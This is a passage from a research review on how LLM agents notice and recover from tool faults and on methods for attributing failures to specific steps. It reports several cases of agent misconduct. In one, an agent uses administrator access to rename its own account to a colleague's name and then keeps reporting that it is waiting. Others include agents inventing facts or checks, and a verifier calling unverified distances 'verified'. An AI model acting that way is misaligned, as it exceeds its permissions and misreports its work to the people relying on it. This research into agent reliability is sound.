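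Because an agent can notice a fault and respond badly, or miss it and still finish the task, Kraishan also scored replanning and recovery. An agent counted as replanning if its first call after the fault used a different tool or different arguments from the affected call. It counted as recovering if the environment ended in the same state as in the model's own fault-free run of that task. Using the model's own run as the reference avoids counting an inability to do the task as a failure to recover.

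In 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their instruct counterparts and replanned 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ detectably (−2.4 points, with an interval from −9.3 to +4.5). Qwen3 had the largest differences, at −16.6 points for noticing and +17.8 for replanning. Neither difference was statistically reliable for DeepSeek. For Claude, the difference in noticing depended on how Kraishan modelled the data, and the difference in replanning was not reliable. These results come from only three pairs of models, and one pair contributes most of the effect, so they do not support a claim about reasoning models in general.

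Kraishan suggests that deliberation may help a model think of alternative actions more than it helps the model check a returned value. The way the experiment measured these two behaviours could also explain the results. A reasoning model may check the value while deliberating and then simply act. If the judge didn't see the deliberation, it would count that agent as having replanned without noticing anything, which is the pattern in the results.

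The replanning score is also hard to interpret. Kraishan's definition counts a different call as replanning, which includes accepting a wrong value and moving on to the next step but excludes sensibly repeating a call after a timeout. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent handles faults better. In these trials, choosing the reasoning version of a model brought no measurable protection against tool faults.

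Noticing a fault did not clearly lead to recovery either. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. These overall rates are misleading because they mix fault types, and corruption, the fault agents notice least, is also one of the least disruptive to the end state. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also controlled for the model, the odds ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

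In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a different design that makes the steps between noticing a fault and recovering from it easier to follow. They recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows and cut each recording off at a chosen tool result. They then gave agents the same history with the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure at that point, and let them continue. All agents therefore met the same fault at the same point, unlike Kraishan's agents, which each took their own path through the task.

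Across ten recent models and 167 such sets of three, a wrong value roughly halved task success compared with the correct value. Explicit failures reduced it less. *RITE* reports that agents failed at three successive points. Many never recognized that the value might be wrong, some recognized it but did not fetch the value again from its source, and some fetched the right value but did not carry it through to the final answer. With an added component that checked the agent's state, agents noticed and refetched more often, but final success improved only a little.

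*RITE* deliberately excludes outdated values, such as the furniture dealer's stale price. An agent can recognize an outdated value only with earlier or dated evidence, which the agents in these workflows did not have. Even the low success rates in *RITE* therefore come from a test that omits one of the hardest cases.

### Fault-free runs that disagree

A recovery rate, like a detection rate, should be compared with a baseline. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same agent can take different paths through the same task. Kraishan compared pairs of fault-free runs of the same model on the same task and found that only 63.3% of pairs ended in the same state. Every recorded field had to match, so a slight difference in the wording of a message would presumably count as a disagreement.

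Two runs without faults reach the same end state only about 63% of the time, so even an agent that handled every timeout perfectly would match the reference run at about that rate. The observed rate after a timeout was 59.6%. This difference of less than four points is within the normal variation between runs, whereas treating the single reference run as the truth would suggest that timeouts spoil about 40% of tasks. The same applies to schema drift and corruption.

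Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. That figure is hard to interpret because Kraishan states both that later calls behave normally after every fault and that no retry can undo a missing tool. If the tool stayed unavailable, some tasks may have become impossible, and the low rate would reflect the lost tool more than the agent's response.

The baseline is also noisy, with a confidence interval from 53.1% to 73.2%, so a fault that ruined one task in twenty could easily go undetected. It also varies greatly between models. Two fault-free runs matched 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking, but only 41.7% of the time for both DeepSeek models and the Qwen3 thinking model. A 40% recovery rate would therefore be a bad sign for Haiku, though quite normal for the other three.

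One way to reduce this problem is to define success in advance instead of comparing two runs. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) does this with simple tasks such as booking the cheapest flight, where a script checks that the right passenger has a confirmed seat. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, and passed about 97% of the tasks when there were no faults and the request's wording was unchanged.

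Gupta compared two agent designs. ReAct, the basic loop of reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors (80.9%). Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta concludes that the simpler design handles faults better, but with so few errors, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The ranking of fault types is based on similarly small numbers. Agents passed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and 75 of 80 with rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests.

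Incomplete responses, the closest thing to a subtle fault in that comparison, did little harm, and 78 of 80 runs still passed. Gupta didn't count these responses as faults encountered or record whether agents noticed them, so the result doesn't show that agents handle them well. The missing parts may not have mattered for the task.

Checking the end state also misses anything the agent only tells the user. In Kraishan's experiment, a trial can count as recovered when the agent reports a wrong value but never writes it anywhere, because the environment is unchanged. The dealer's agent would pass this test, since its €4,720 quotation changed no record. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) found a similar gap in a set of faults modelled on real production incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where the values could be traced, and about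 two thirds of the runs with such spread still passed. A high completion rate is therefore poor evidence that agents caught the wrong values.

### Stronger models

By late 2026, much more capable models were available than those in Kraishan's experiment. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and most can be completed in more than one way. Each fault in the benchmark is either an explicit error or a wrong value, and it affects either only the first call to a tool or every call.

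With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when there was no fault, 49% when the first call returned an error message, and under 6% when it returned a wrong value. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 71%, 60% and 7%. In both fault conditions, repeating the call once would have produced a correct result.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. With each tenfold increase in size, success on fault-free tasks rose by about 18 points, but recovery from faults rose by only about 5. The trend is rough at best because it comes from only six models by several developers, but it gives no sign that increasing model size will quickly fix the problem.

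*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports a test in which agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The faulty service could ignore one condition and return a count for the others, with a status code that signals success. Three models from a newer generation, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave a wrong count in 70.2% of faulty runs, compared with 74.0% for seven open-weight models.

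This similarity is weak evidence of how carefully the stronger models read, because no single response contained a sign of the fault. The agent received only a number, could not see the records behind it, and got the same number if it asked again. It could have exposed the fault only by asking a different question. Dip and colleagues also found this problem in public research services. When they sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 of them, 11 answered at least one request with a result that looked normal but was wrong or incomplete.

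These results on newer models can't be compared directly with Kraishan's 58.8%, because they come from different tasks and measure success or recovery. They do show that the difference between error messages and wrong values persists in more capable models than Kraishan tested, but not whether these models notice more of the wrong values and then fail at a later step.

### Why warnings helped in some experiments

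In the second set of trials with the Claude pair, Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference to the detection of wrong values (60.6% without the line, 59.6% with it), recovery or false alarms.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) had found that a similar warning helped. It gave models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which had changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the answer. Many models copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it. When the models reasoned step by step, adding a warning that the tool could be wrong and a request to verify its output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4, already at 86%, gained three points.

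Warnings also helped models in ToolMaze, but mainly the stronger ones. In the prompt, Zhu and colleagues warned agents that tools might fail and told them to check whether returned data made sense, and to stop and report the problem if no tool could complete a step. The table shows how often agents recovered from a wrong value that a retry would have fixed.

| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt with warning |
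|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 7.1% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 55.0% |

Kraishan explains the disagreement with *Tools Fail* by the difference in tasks: the models in *Tools Fail* had a single calculator output to assess, while Kraishan's agents had to spot an anomaly in the middle of a longer task. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the agents in ToolMaze were also in the middle of a task.

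The experiments differ in how easily an agent could tell that a value was wrong. A model can redo arithmetic itself, and Sun and colleagues found that models were better at rejecting a calculator's wrong results for problems they could solve without it. In a second test, models had to judge the output of a household robot's object detector and action planner from an image and a description of the task. In most cases there, the disclaimer alone changed little. The wrong values in ToolMaze had to be detectable by common sense, so they included negative prices and Tokyo's weather in response to a question about Beijing. Kraishan changed a number by 20 to 60 percent. A share price that is 30 percent too high looks normal to an agent that hasn't seen the correct price, and a reminder to check the price doesn't supply the correct one.

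The warnings also differ in what they allow the agent to do. Kraishan's system prompt instructed agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, and the warning added only an instruction to check. The ToolMaze prompt explicitly allowed the agent to give up, which was the correct response on simple tasks where a tool kept returning wrong values and no alternative existed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on these tasks rose from 5% to 54% with the warning. Permission to stop can't explain the gains in the table, though, because those faults called for a retry.

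Dip and colleagues tested evidence and permission separately. Their harness sends extra queries to check each count. Suppose a service reports 120 records that are red and large. The harness also queries the number of red records that are not large and the total number of red records. The large and not-large counts must add up to the total. If the service ignores the size condition, it returns 120 for all three queries, so at least one of the answers must be wrong.

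For the seven open-weight models, the results were as follows:

- A general instruction to be cautious left 73.3% of answers wrong, about the same as no protection (74.0%).
- A warning that a specific result had failed the check left 70.1% wrong.
- The same warning, with permission to answer that the count could not be determined, left 18.2% wrong.
- A harness that withheld the failed result, together with a checklist in the prompt, left 1.7% wrong.

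The agents noticed the warning but by default still gave a number. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. As in *RITE*, the agents failed after noticing the problem, which suggests that a prompt needs to say what the agent may do with a doubtful result. Giving that permission did not work reliably either, since the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Wrong answers did fall, but when the fault repeated on every call, the agents mostly declined to answer rather than finding the right value.

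A warning can also make an agent reject good results. With the calculator, smaller models such as GPT-3.5 went from trusting outputs too much to rejecting many correct ones. In the counting task, the warning with permission to abstain lowered accuracy on fault-free tasks only slightly, from 84.9% without protection to 83.5%. Zhu and colleagues found large gains in ToolMaze, but they used their warning only in runs with a fault, so they did not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon a fault-free task.

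## Finding the step where a fault began

When a working agent accepts a wrong value, someone later has to find where that value entered the run. In AgentChaosBench, Zhang and colleagues tested whether detectors could name the faulty component, but one agent or tool may act dozens of times in a run, so its name alone doesn't identify the step. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying, from the log of a failed run, both the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong.

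### The decisive step

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They consider systems in which several agents take turns, so each step is one action by one agent. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, let the later steps change accordingly, and call the result τ′. Step t contains a decisive error if

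Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one is the decisive step.

In the furniture dealer's trace, correcting either the price at span 3 or the quotation at span 6 would have prevented the failure. Span 3 comes first, so it is the decisive step. The timeout at span 5 is not decisive, because the quotation would still have been €520 too low without it.

The definition refers to a run that never happened, so the decisive step is hard to label. It also doesn't specify what counts as a correct action. If the correction may contain the finished answer, replacing the first step would make almost any run succeed. What happens after the correction is unclear too. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means every later mistake is corrected too, so the decisive step would be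 the first mistake in the log, however harmless. If the agents instead continue on their own, they may make a new mistake or succeed by luck. When a run contains two independent fatal errors, correcting only one doesn't make the run succeed.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts read the logs and judge which step was decisive. If an agent had searched the web, the experts visited the pages to check whether the information was there. They spent 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three settled these by discussion. The experts did not re-run a system with the step corrected, so their labels are careful opinions about what would have happened.

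### Who&When and its three methods

The resulting dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of them, each for a single question, and the dataset has one log of 5 to 10 steps from each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways for a language model, GPT-4o, to read a log:

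- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and decides whether a mistake has just occurred. The search ends at the first "yes".
- **Halving.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

The table shows accuracy in percent when the model did not know the correct answer to the question.

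| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

The paper's headline accuracy figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. The 53.5% is the average for reading the whole log at once, and the 14.2% is the average for reading it step by step. Both averages cover short and long logs, with and without the correct answer provided.

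On short logs, all three methods identified the step where the fault began less often than the paper's random baseline. That baseline looks too high, possibly because Zhang, Yin and colleagues excluded some steps from the random choice. The short logs have 8.7 steps on average, so a uniform guess would be right about 12% of the time. The methods did only slightly better than that.

Reading the whole log at once helps a model compare the agents, but the model can easily miss a single step in a long text. When it reads step by step, one false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly objected to 10% of sound steps, it would reach a decisive step at position 20 in only 14% of runs (0.9 to the power of 19). Finding the step by repeatedly halving a 100-step log takes about seven decisions, all of which have to be right. On logs of more than 90 steps, the step accuracy of all three methods fell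 to nearly zero.

These methods are more useful when a rough answer is enough. On the long logs, reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time. Over the whole set of long logs, all three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. A team could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though it could not trust the diagnosis of any one run.

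Some of the misses happen because an obvious error draws attention away from the subtler one that began the failure, as two examples illustrate. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that failed because of a badly worded web search at step 3. The model instead identified a later step that contained the words "file not found" as the origin. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which an agent fetched a sales file with the wrong date at step 2, but a small model, Qwen3-8B, identified a code error at step 6 as the origin.

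### Filtering out the normal steps

One way to shorten long logs is to remove most of the steps before a judge reads them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that does this, DuoTrace, in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. It is built around a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. They trained the network only on successful runs, so it rebuilds ordinary steps well and unusual ones badly. The rebuilding error serves as an anomaly score.

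The network takes into account what each step says, how it relates to the question and to earlier steps, and which step invoked which. DuoTrace then standardizes the scores within the run, giving each step a value Z, and computes

R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z of the invoking step)

The second term, weighted by α, favours steps where the run suddenly turns strange over steps that continue a strange passage. DuoTrace keeps the 20% of steps with the highest R, adds the steps directly before and after each one in the chain of calls, and passes them all to the judge.

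The filter raised accuracy in identifying the agent at fault by an average of 11.2 percentage points across six judges, and accuracy in identifying the step by 7.7. The most accurate combination paired the filter with CORRECT, an existing prompting method that draws on a store of known errors. Adding the filter raised CORRECT's accuracy from 62.5% to 72.3% for the agent and from 41.9% to 50.0% for the step. It also cut CORRECT's running time on the long logs from 81 minutes to 33.

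The filter seems to work better than the judges that use it. On short logs, the filter's top fifth of steps is at most two steps, and it contained the labelled step 98.4% of the time. Picking one of those two at random would be right about half the time, yet five of the six judges scored between 33% and 48%. The judges also receive the neighbouring steps, apparently without the scores, so some of the filter's information doesn't reach them.

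If that 98.4% holds up, most decisive steps in these logs differ measurably from steps in successful runs, even where judges overlook them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a failure resembling normal behaviour may score low and never reach the judge. The results are also much weaker on one set of real-world failures from a newer benchmark, LongRCA Bench, where CORRECT named the right step in 22.9% of cases with the filter and 9.4% without it.

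### Following dependencies between steps

A filter finds unusual steps but doesn't establish which of them caused the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to look for the cause. A language model first lists every step that looks wrong, with a reason. It then draws an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. Finally, the model uses the graph, the log and the correct answer to propose a decisive step.

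A second stage checks the steps connected to that proposal. A model writes a corrected version of the whole run. For each step i, DCFA combines the corrected steps up to i with the original steps after it, and a model predicts how this mixed run would end. S(i) measures how close the predicted ending is to the correct answer, so the benefit of correcting step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

DCFA follows the arrows forwards and backwards from the proposed step as long as this benefit is positive, then chooses among the steps it has collected.

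In one run, the agents had to find a character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The web agent returned incomplete definitions of the language at step 8. The coordinating agent passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third agent invented a solution at step 12. DCFA identified step 12 as the origin of the fault, which matched the label. Its stated reason was that correcting step 8 or 9 would not have fully rescued the run, but nobody re-ran the agents to check this. With complete definitions from step 8, the third agent might not have needed to invent a solution.

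Wang and colleagues also widen the definition to cover runs with several fatal errors. When no single correction would make the run succeed, they choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. But identifying that step now depends on a model's prediction and a measure of text similarity.

DCFA identified the right step in 44.8% of short logs and 20.7% of long ones, averaged over six models. The best competing method in the same tests averaged 32.3% and 16.7%. The gain on long logs is two or three logs out of 58. The first stage accounts for most of the improvement on short logs. The second stage adds two to three percentage points overall and increases running time from about 32 seconds to 300.

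### Replaying a run with one step changed

The most direct way to test whether correcting a step would have prevented a failure is to correct it and let the run continue. To label failed runs for *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a model the log, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting at the first step, the model proposed a small correction that did not give away the solution, and the agents continued from there. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to success. They also corrupted one step of a successful run and, if the run then failed, labelled that step.

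Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs without human annotators. But some labels may be wrong because a re-run can succeed by luck. If re-runs succeeded 20% of the time whatever the correction, a search that accepts the first success would stop within the first five steps in 67% of runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this problem by having the agent redo a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This answers a slightly different question, because the redone step may not be correct. The method's validation used only synthetic cases.

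*AgenTracer* uses replays only to produce training data. The finished tool is a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to read a log once and name the agent and step at fault. During training, a guess one step away from the labelled step still earned 61% of the reward for the step. When the model was not given the correct answer to the agents' task, training raised its step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on short logs and from 3.4% to 20.7% on long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, performed about as well, scoring 38.8% on short logs and 19.0% on long ones, where the difference amounts to a single log.

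A diagnosis can be useful even at this accuracy. When the researchers gave the tool's explanations to three multi-agent systems before their next attempt, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. Feedback from CRITIC, an older self-correction method, sometimes lowered the systems' performance.

### Comparing failed and successful re-runs

Spectrum analysis also re-runs the system, but without correcting anything. Programmers have long used it to find bugs. They suspect a line of code if it runs in most failing tests and few passing ones. Ge and colleagues adapted the method to agents in a tool called FAMAS, which runs the failed task another 20 times. A language model converts each log into a list of actions and groups those that mean the same thing, since agents rarely word an action the same way twice.

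For each action in the original failed run, FAMAS counts three quantities:

- F is the number of failed runs that contain the action.
- M is the number of failed runs that don't.
- S is the number of successful runs that contain it.

In F and S, a run in which the action occurs f times counts as λ^(f − 1) instead of 1, with λ = 0.9, so repetition lowers its weight slightly. The base score comes from an older formula called Kulczynski2:

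K = ½ × [F / (F + M) + F / (F + S)]

The first fraction is high if the action occurs in most failures, and the second if it occurs mainly in failures. The full suspiciousness score is

Suspiciousness = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

Here β is the action's share of all the actions its agent took across all runs, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action occurs. The factor α is larger for actions repeated in the original failed run. If the action occurs f₀ times there, α = 1 + log(f₀) / log(1/λ).

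In an example with invented numbers, a system fails a task, and of four re-runs, two fail and two succeed. In every failed run, the web agent makes a search that returns the wrong page, and in the original run it tries the same search twice. The planning agent writes a plan once in every run.

| | Search returning the wrong page | Writing a plan |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 2.9 | 3 |
| M | 0 | 0 |
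| S | 0 | 2 |
| K | 1 | 0.8 |
| α | 1 + log 2 / log 1.11 = 7.58 | 1 |
| β | 4 of 12 actions = 0.33 | 5 of 10 actions = 0.5 |
| γ | 3 of 5 runs = 0.6 | 5 of 5 runs = 1 |
| Suspiciousness | 16.2 | 2.4 |

The search ranks first by a wide margin, mostly because the agent repeated it. If the agent had searched once in the original run, the search would have scored 2.0, and the harmless plan would have ranked first. With λ = 0.9, a single repetition multiplies the score by more than seven. This fits the published results. Using the full formula instead of K alone raised accuracy from 19.8% to 23.8% on short logs, but from 24.1% to 41.4% on long ones, where agents have more chances to retry.

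FAMAS takes 105 minutes per failure on average, and it needs a way to check whether each re-run succeeded. If a run places orders or sends emails, a team would need a sandbox to repeat it 20 times safely. The method also depends on the task sometimes succeeding. With the furniture dealer's stale price, every re-run would fail, so there would be no successful runs to compare with the failures.

### Whether the scores are comparable

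The table gives the step accuracy, in percent, of all these methods on the same 184 logs. The overall figures weight every log equally.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs | Overall | Used the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 15.3 | 8.8 | 13.2 | No |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 25.5 | 7.0 | 19.7 | Yes |
| FAMAS | 23.8 | 41.4 | 29.3 | To check re-runs |
| AgenTracer | 37.3 | 20.7 | 32.1 | No |
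| DCFA, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.2 | 22.4 | 43.5 | Yes |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 58.7 | 31.0 | 50.0 | Not stated |

The highest overall figure, 50.0% from 2026, is well above anything GPT-4o achieved in 2025, and the gap is too large to be an accident of measurement. Smaller differences mean little because the methods use different underlying models and only some were given the correct answer. Results also vary between papers for the same test. *AgenTracer* reports that DeepSeek-R1 named the right step about 30% of the time when it read the short logs all at once, while *DCFA* reports 17%.

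FAMAS's lead on the long logs is also doubtful because its scoring seems more lenient. FAMAS identifies a type of action, which may cover both a search at step 3 and its retry at step 21. As Ge and colleagues describe the scoring, FAMAS gets credit for the right action without identifying which occurrence came first, while the other methods must identify the exact step.

Problems with the labels also limit how much a score can mean. The experts were often unsure, and some labels don't show that the harness crashed or mark a step after the fault had already entered, as a later section discusses. A method that found the true origin in these cases would count as wrong.

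### Asking for every error

Some benchmarks don't require a method to pick a single step. MP-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues also used to test DuoTrace, accepts several defensible causes for one failure and scores how highly a method ranks them. According to Wang and colleagues, TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, requires methods to find all the errors in a trajectory.

For the furniture dealer's trace, a complete list would include both the stale price and the timeout, although only the price was decisive. For the Unlambda run, it would include the incomplete definitions, the failure to check them and the invented solution. Making such a list is easier than finding the decisive error, because the annotator has to judge only whether each step was wrong, not how the run would have ended without it. The list also includes errors that did no harm in one run but could make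 a later one fail. However, it doesn't show which error to fix first.

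## Evidence against an error that agents had and did not use

An agent can still recover from an early error if a later tool result contradicts it and the agent acts on that result. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied how often agents had such evidence before they failed, and what they did with it.

### An agent that renamed its own account

The main example comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. An agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login for the chat. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Alex in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited.

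For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, it had copied nothing and had never restored the account's name.

The log contains 201 events, but only two of the agent's actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Both were valid operations, so a search for error statuses would probably have missed them. Wang and colleagues found two observations in the log that exposed the mistake, but the agent reacted to neither. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have undone the damage, because the new name was stored in the chat system.

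### What the study recorded

The study's 95 failed runs come from two public collections and do not include the renamed account. Of these, 88 are from Who&When, the human-labelled dataset from the previous section, with 29 by Magentic-One and 59 by automatically assembled teams. The other seven come from MAD, another collection of failures in multi-agent systems.

The annotator was an LLM, Anthropic's Claude, with a separate instance for each run. It read the whole log and filled in 38 fields. The most important ones were:

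- **Origin.** The earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, with its step and its kind.
- **Symptom.** The step at which the agents gave the failing answer or the run ended.
- **Evidence.** Whether anything before the symptom contradicted the error, and whether agents acted on it, acknowledged it, never mentioned it or never received it.
- **Response.** Whether anyone flagged a problem, what the agents then did, and whether this removed the wrong state.
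- **Controls.** Which safeguards could have observed the error and reached the affected state.

In 40 runs, the failure started when an agent that had adequate information made a wrong decision. In 25, an agent made something up, such as a fact it had never looked up or a check it had never done. Some agents passed a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path, and the tool reported success. In 10 runs, all by the automatically assembled teams, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents never saw the user's question.

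In the Who&When runs, faults entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. The step where the fault entered matched the step that human experts chose as decisive in 40 of 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, the plan or the agents' list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the step that the experts chose acted on it. If correcting that assumption would have prevented the failure, the earlier step is also the decisive one under Who&When's definition.

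The instructions told the annotator to look for the earliest fault, which may have shifted its answers toward the start of the log. Automated diagnosis tends to err in the opposite direction. When *TrajAudit* (2026), a diagnosis tool for coding agents, missed the labelled step, it named a later one 81% of the time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) supports the finding that faults enter early, without depending on an annotator's reading. It measured the chance of success at different points in 47 coding runs by repeatedly continuing the runs from those points. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run.

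### What agents did with the evidence

In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72%, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the fault entered. The agents treated it as follows:

- In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it.
- In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.
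- In 7 runs, agents acted on the evidence, but the run failed anyway.

These counts leave one run, which may belong to the category for evidence that no agent received.

Agents, tools or verifiers flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, often detected loops through its progress record. Its new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

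These results complicate the distinction between overt and subtle faults. In 27 runs, nothing in the log contradicted the error, so a reader would have needed outside information to find it. In the other 68, a reader could in principle have found the error by comparing parts of the log, even if no field marked it.

### Answers that no agent wrote

While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw them end the same way. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the rejection stopped the agents. The script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

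A text search of all 184 Who&When logs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in no other logs. In 25 of the 26, the script supplied the final answer. This result doesn't depend on the LLM annotator, and anyone with the logs can repeat the search.

Who&When's experts blamed the orchestrator for 4 of these 25 failures and another agent, usually the web-browsing agent, for the other 21. They may have had good reason, since a run might have finished before the filter rejected anything if the web agent had found the right page sooner. But they left the crash out of their labels, and the affected runs make up 43% of the long logs on which researchers have tested attribution methods. A method can therefore score well on these runs by attributing to an agent an answer that the harness produced.

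The crash was an overt fault, with an explicit error in the log, but the labels had no field for it, so it became a silent failure for anyone who relied on them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses a procedure that would avoid this problem. Annotators first decide whether a recorded failure was the agent's or came from a faulty checker, a broken task or the harness. They then diagnose only the agent's failures.

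The crashes also affect the counts of unused evidence. About 16 of the 29 annotated Magentic-One runs ended with an answer from the harness. If evidence arrived shortly before the crash, the agents had little or no time to respond, but the study would still count it as unused.

### Why failed runs exaggerate the problem

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their sample excludes every run that succeeded because the agent used the evidence. This can make agents seem to ignore evidence much more often than they do. Suppose that 200 runs contain an error and evidence against it, and that agents act on the evidence in 100 of them. If 90 of those 100 runs succeed, along with 10 of the 100 in which agents ignore the evidence, then 100 runs fail. Agents ignore the evidence in 90% of the failed runs, but in only 50% of all runs.

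The study's definitions almost guarantee the finding that no response removed the wrong state. The annotator recorded a fault whose consequences reached the failure. If the agents had fully repaired that fault, its consequences would normally have stopped there, and the annotator would have recorded a different one. The paper contains signs of such repairs. In most of the 11 runs where the recorded origin came after the experts' decisive step, that step was a real error that the agents later fixed.

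The annotation has weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well the LLM's records agree with a human's, and the LLM rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. The LLM also had the information that every run had failed, which may have led it to record a clear contradiction where an agent in the middle of the task had only an ambiguous result. It read no successful runs, so we don't know how often it would have found "contradicting" evidence in those as well.

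### A comparison with successful coding runs

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison for coding agents, using 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The runs combined three harnesses with seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label).

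Mistakes were common in both successful and failed runs, and agents recovered from at least one in 71% of the successful runs. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with such signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

If these are percentages of the runs with a signal, agents responded in about 415 of 451 successful runs and 315 of 852 failed ones. That is 56% of all runs with a signal, compared with 37% of the failed ones. By the same counts, about 57% of the runs with a response succeeded, compared with 6% of those without one.

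That contrast probably overstates how much responding helps. In failed runs, Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before the run became unrecoverable, defined as the point after which they saw no successful correction. Successful runs have no such point, so their agents had the whole run to respond. In the median failed run, the agent made the decisive error at step 7, the run became unrecoverable at about step 12, and the first visible sign of the error came at about step 16. Many agents therefore had no visible sign to respond to before the run became unrecoverable.

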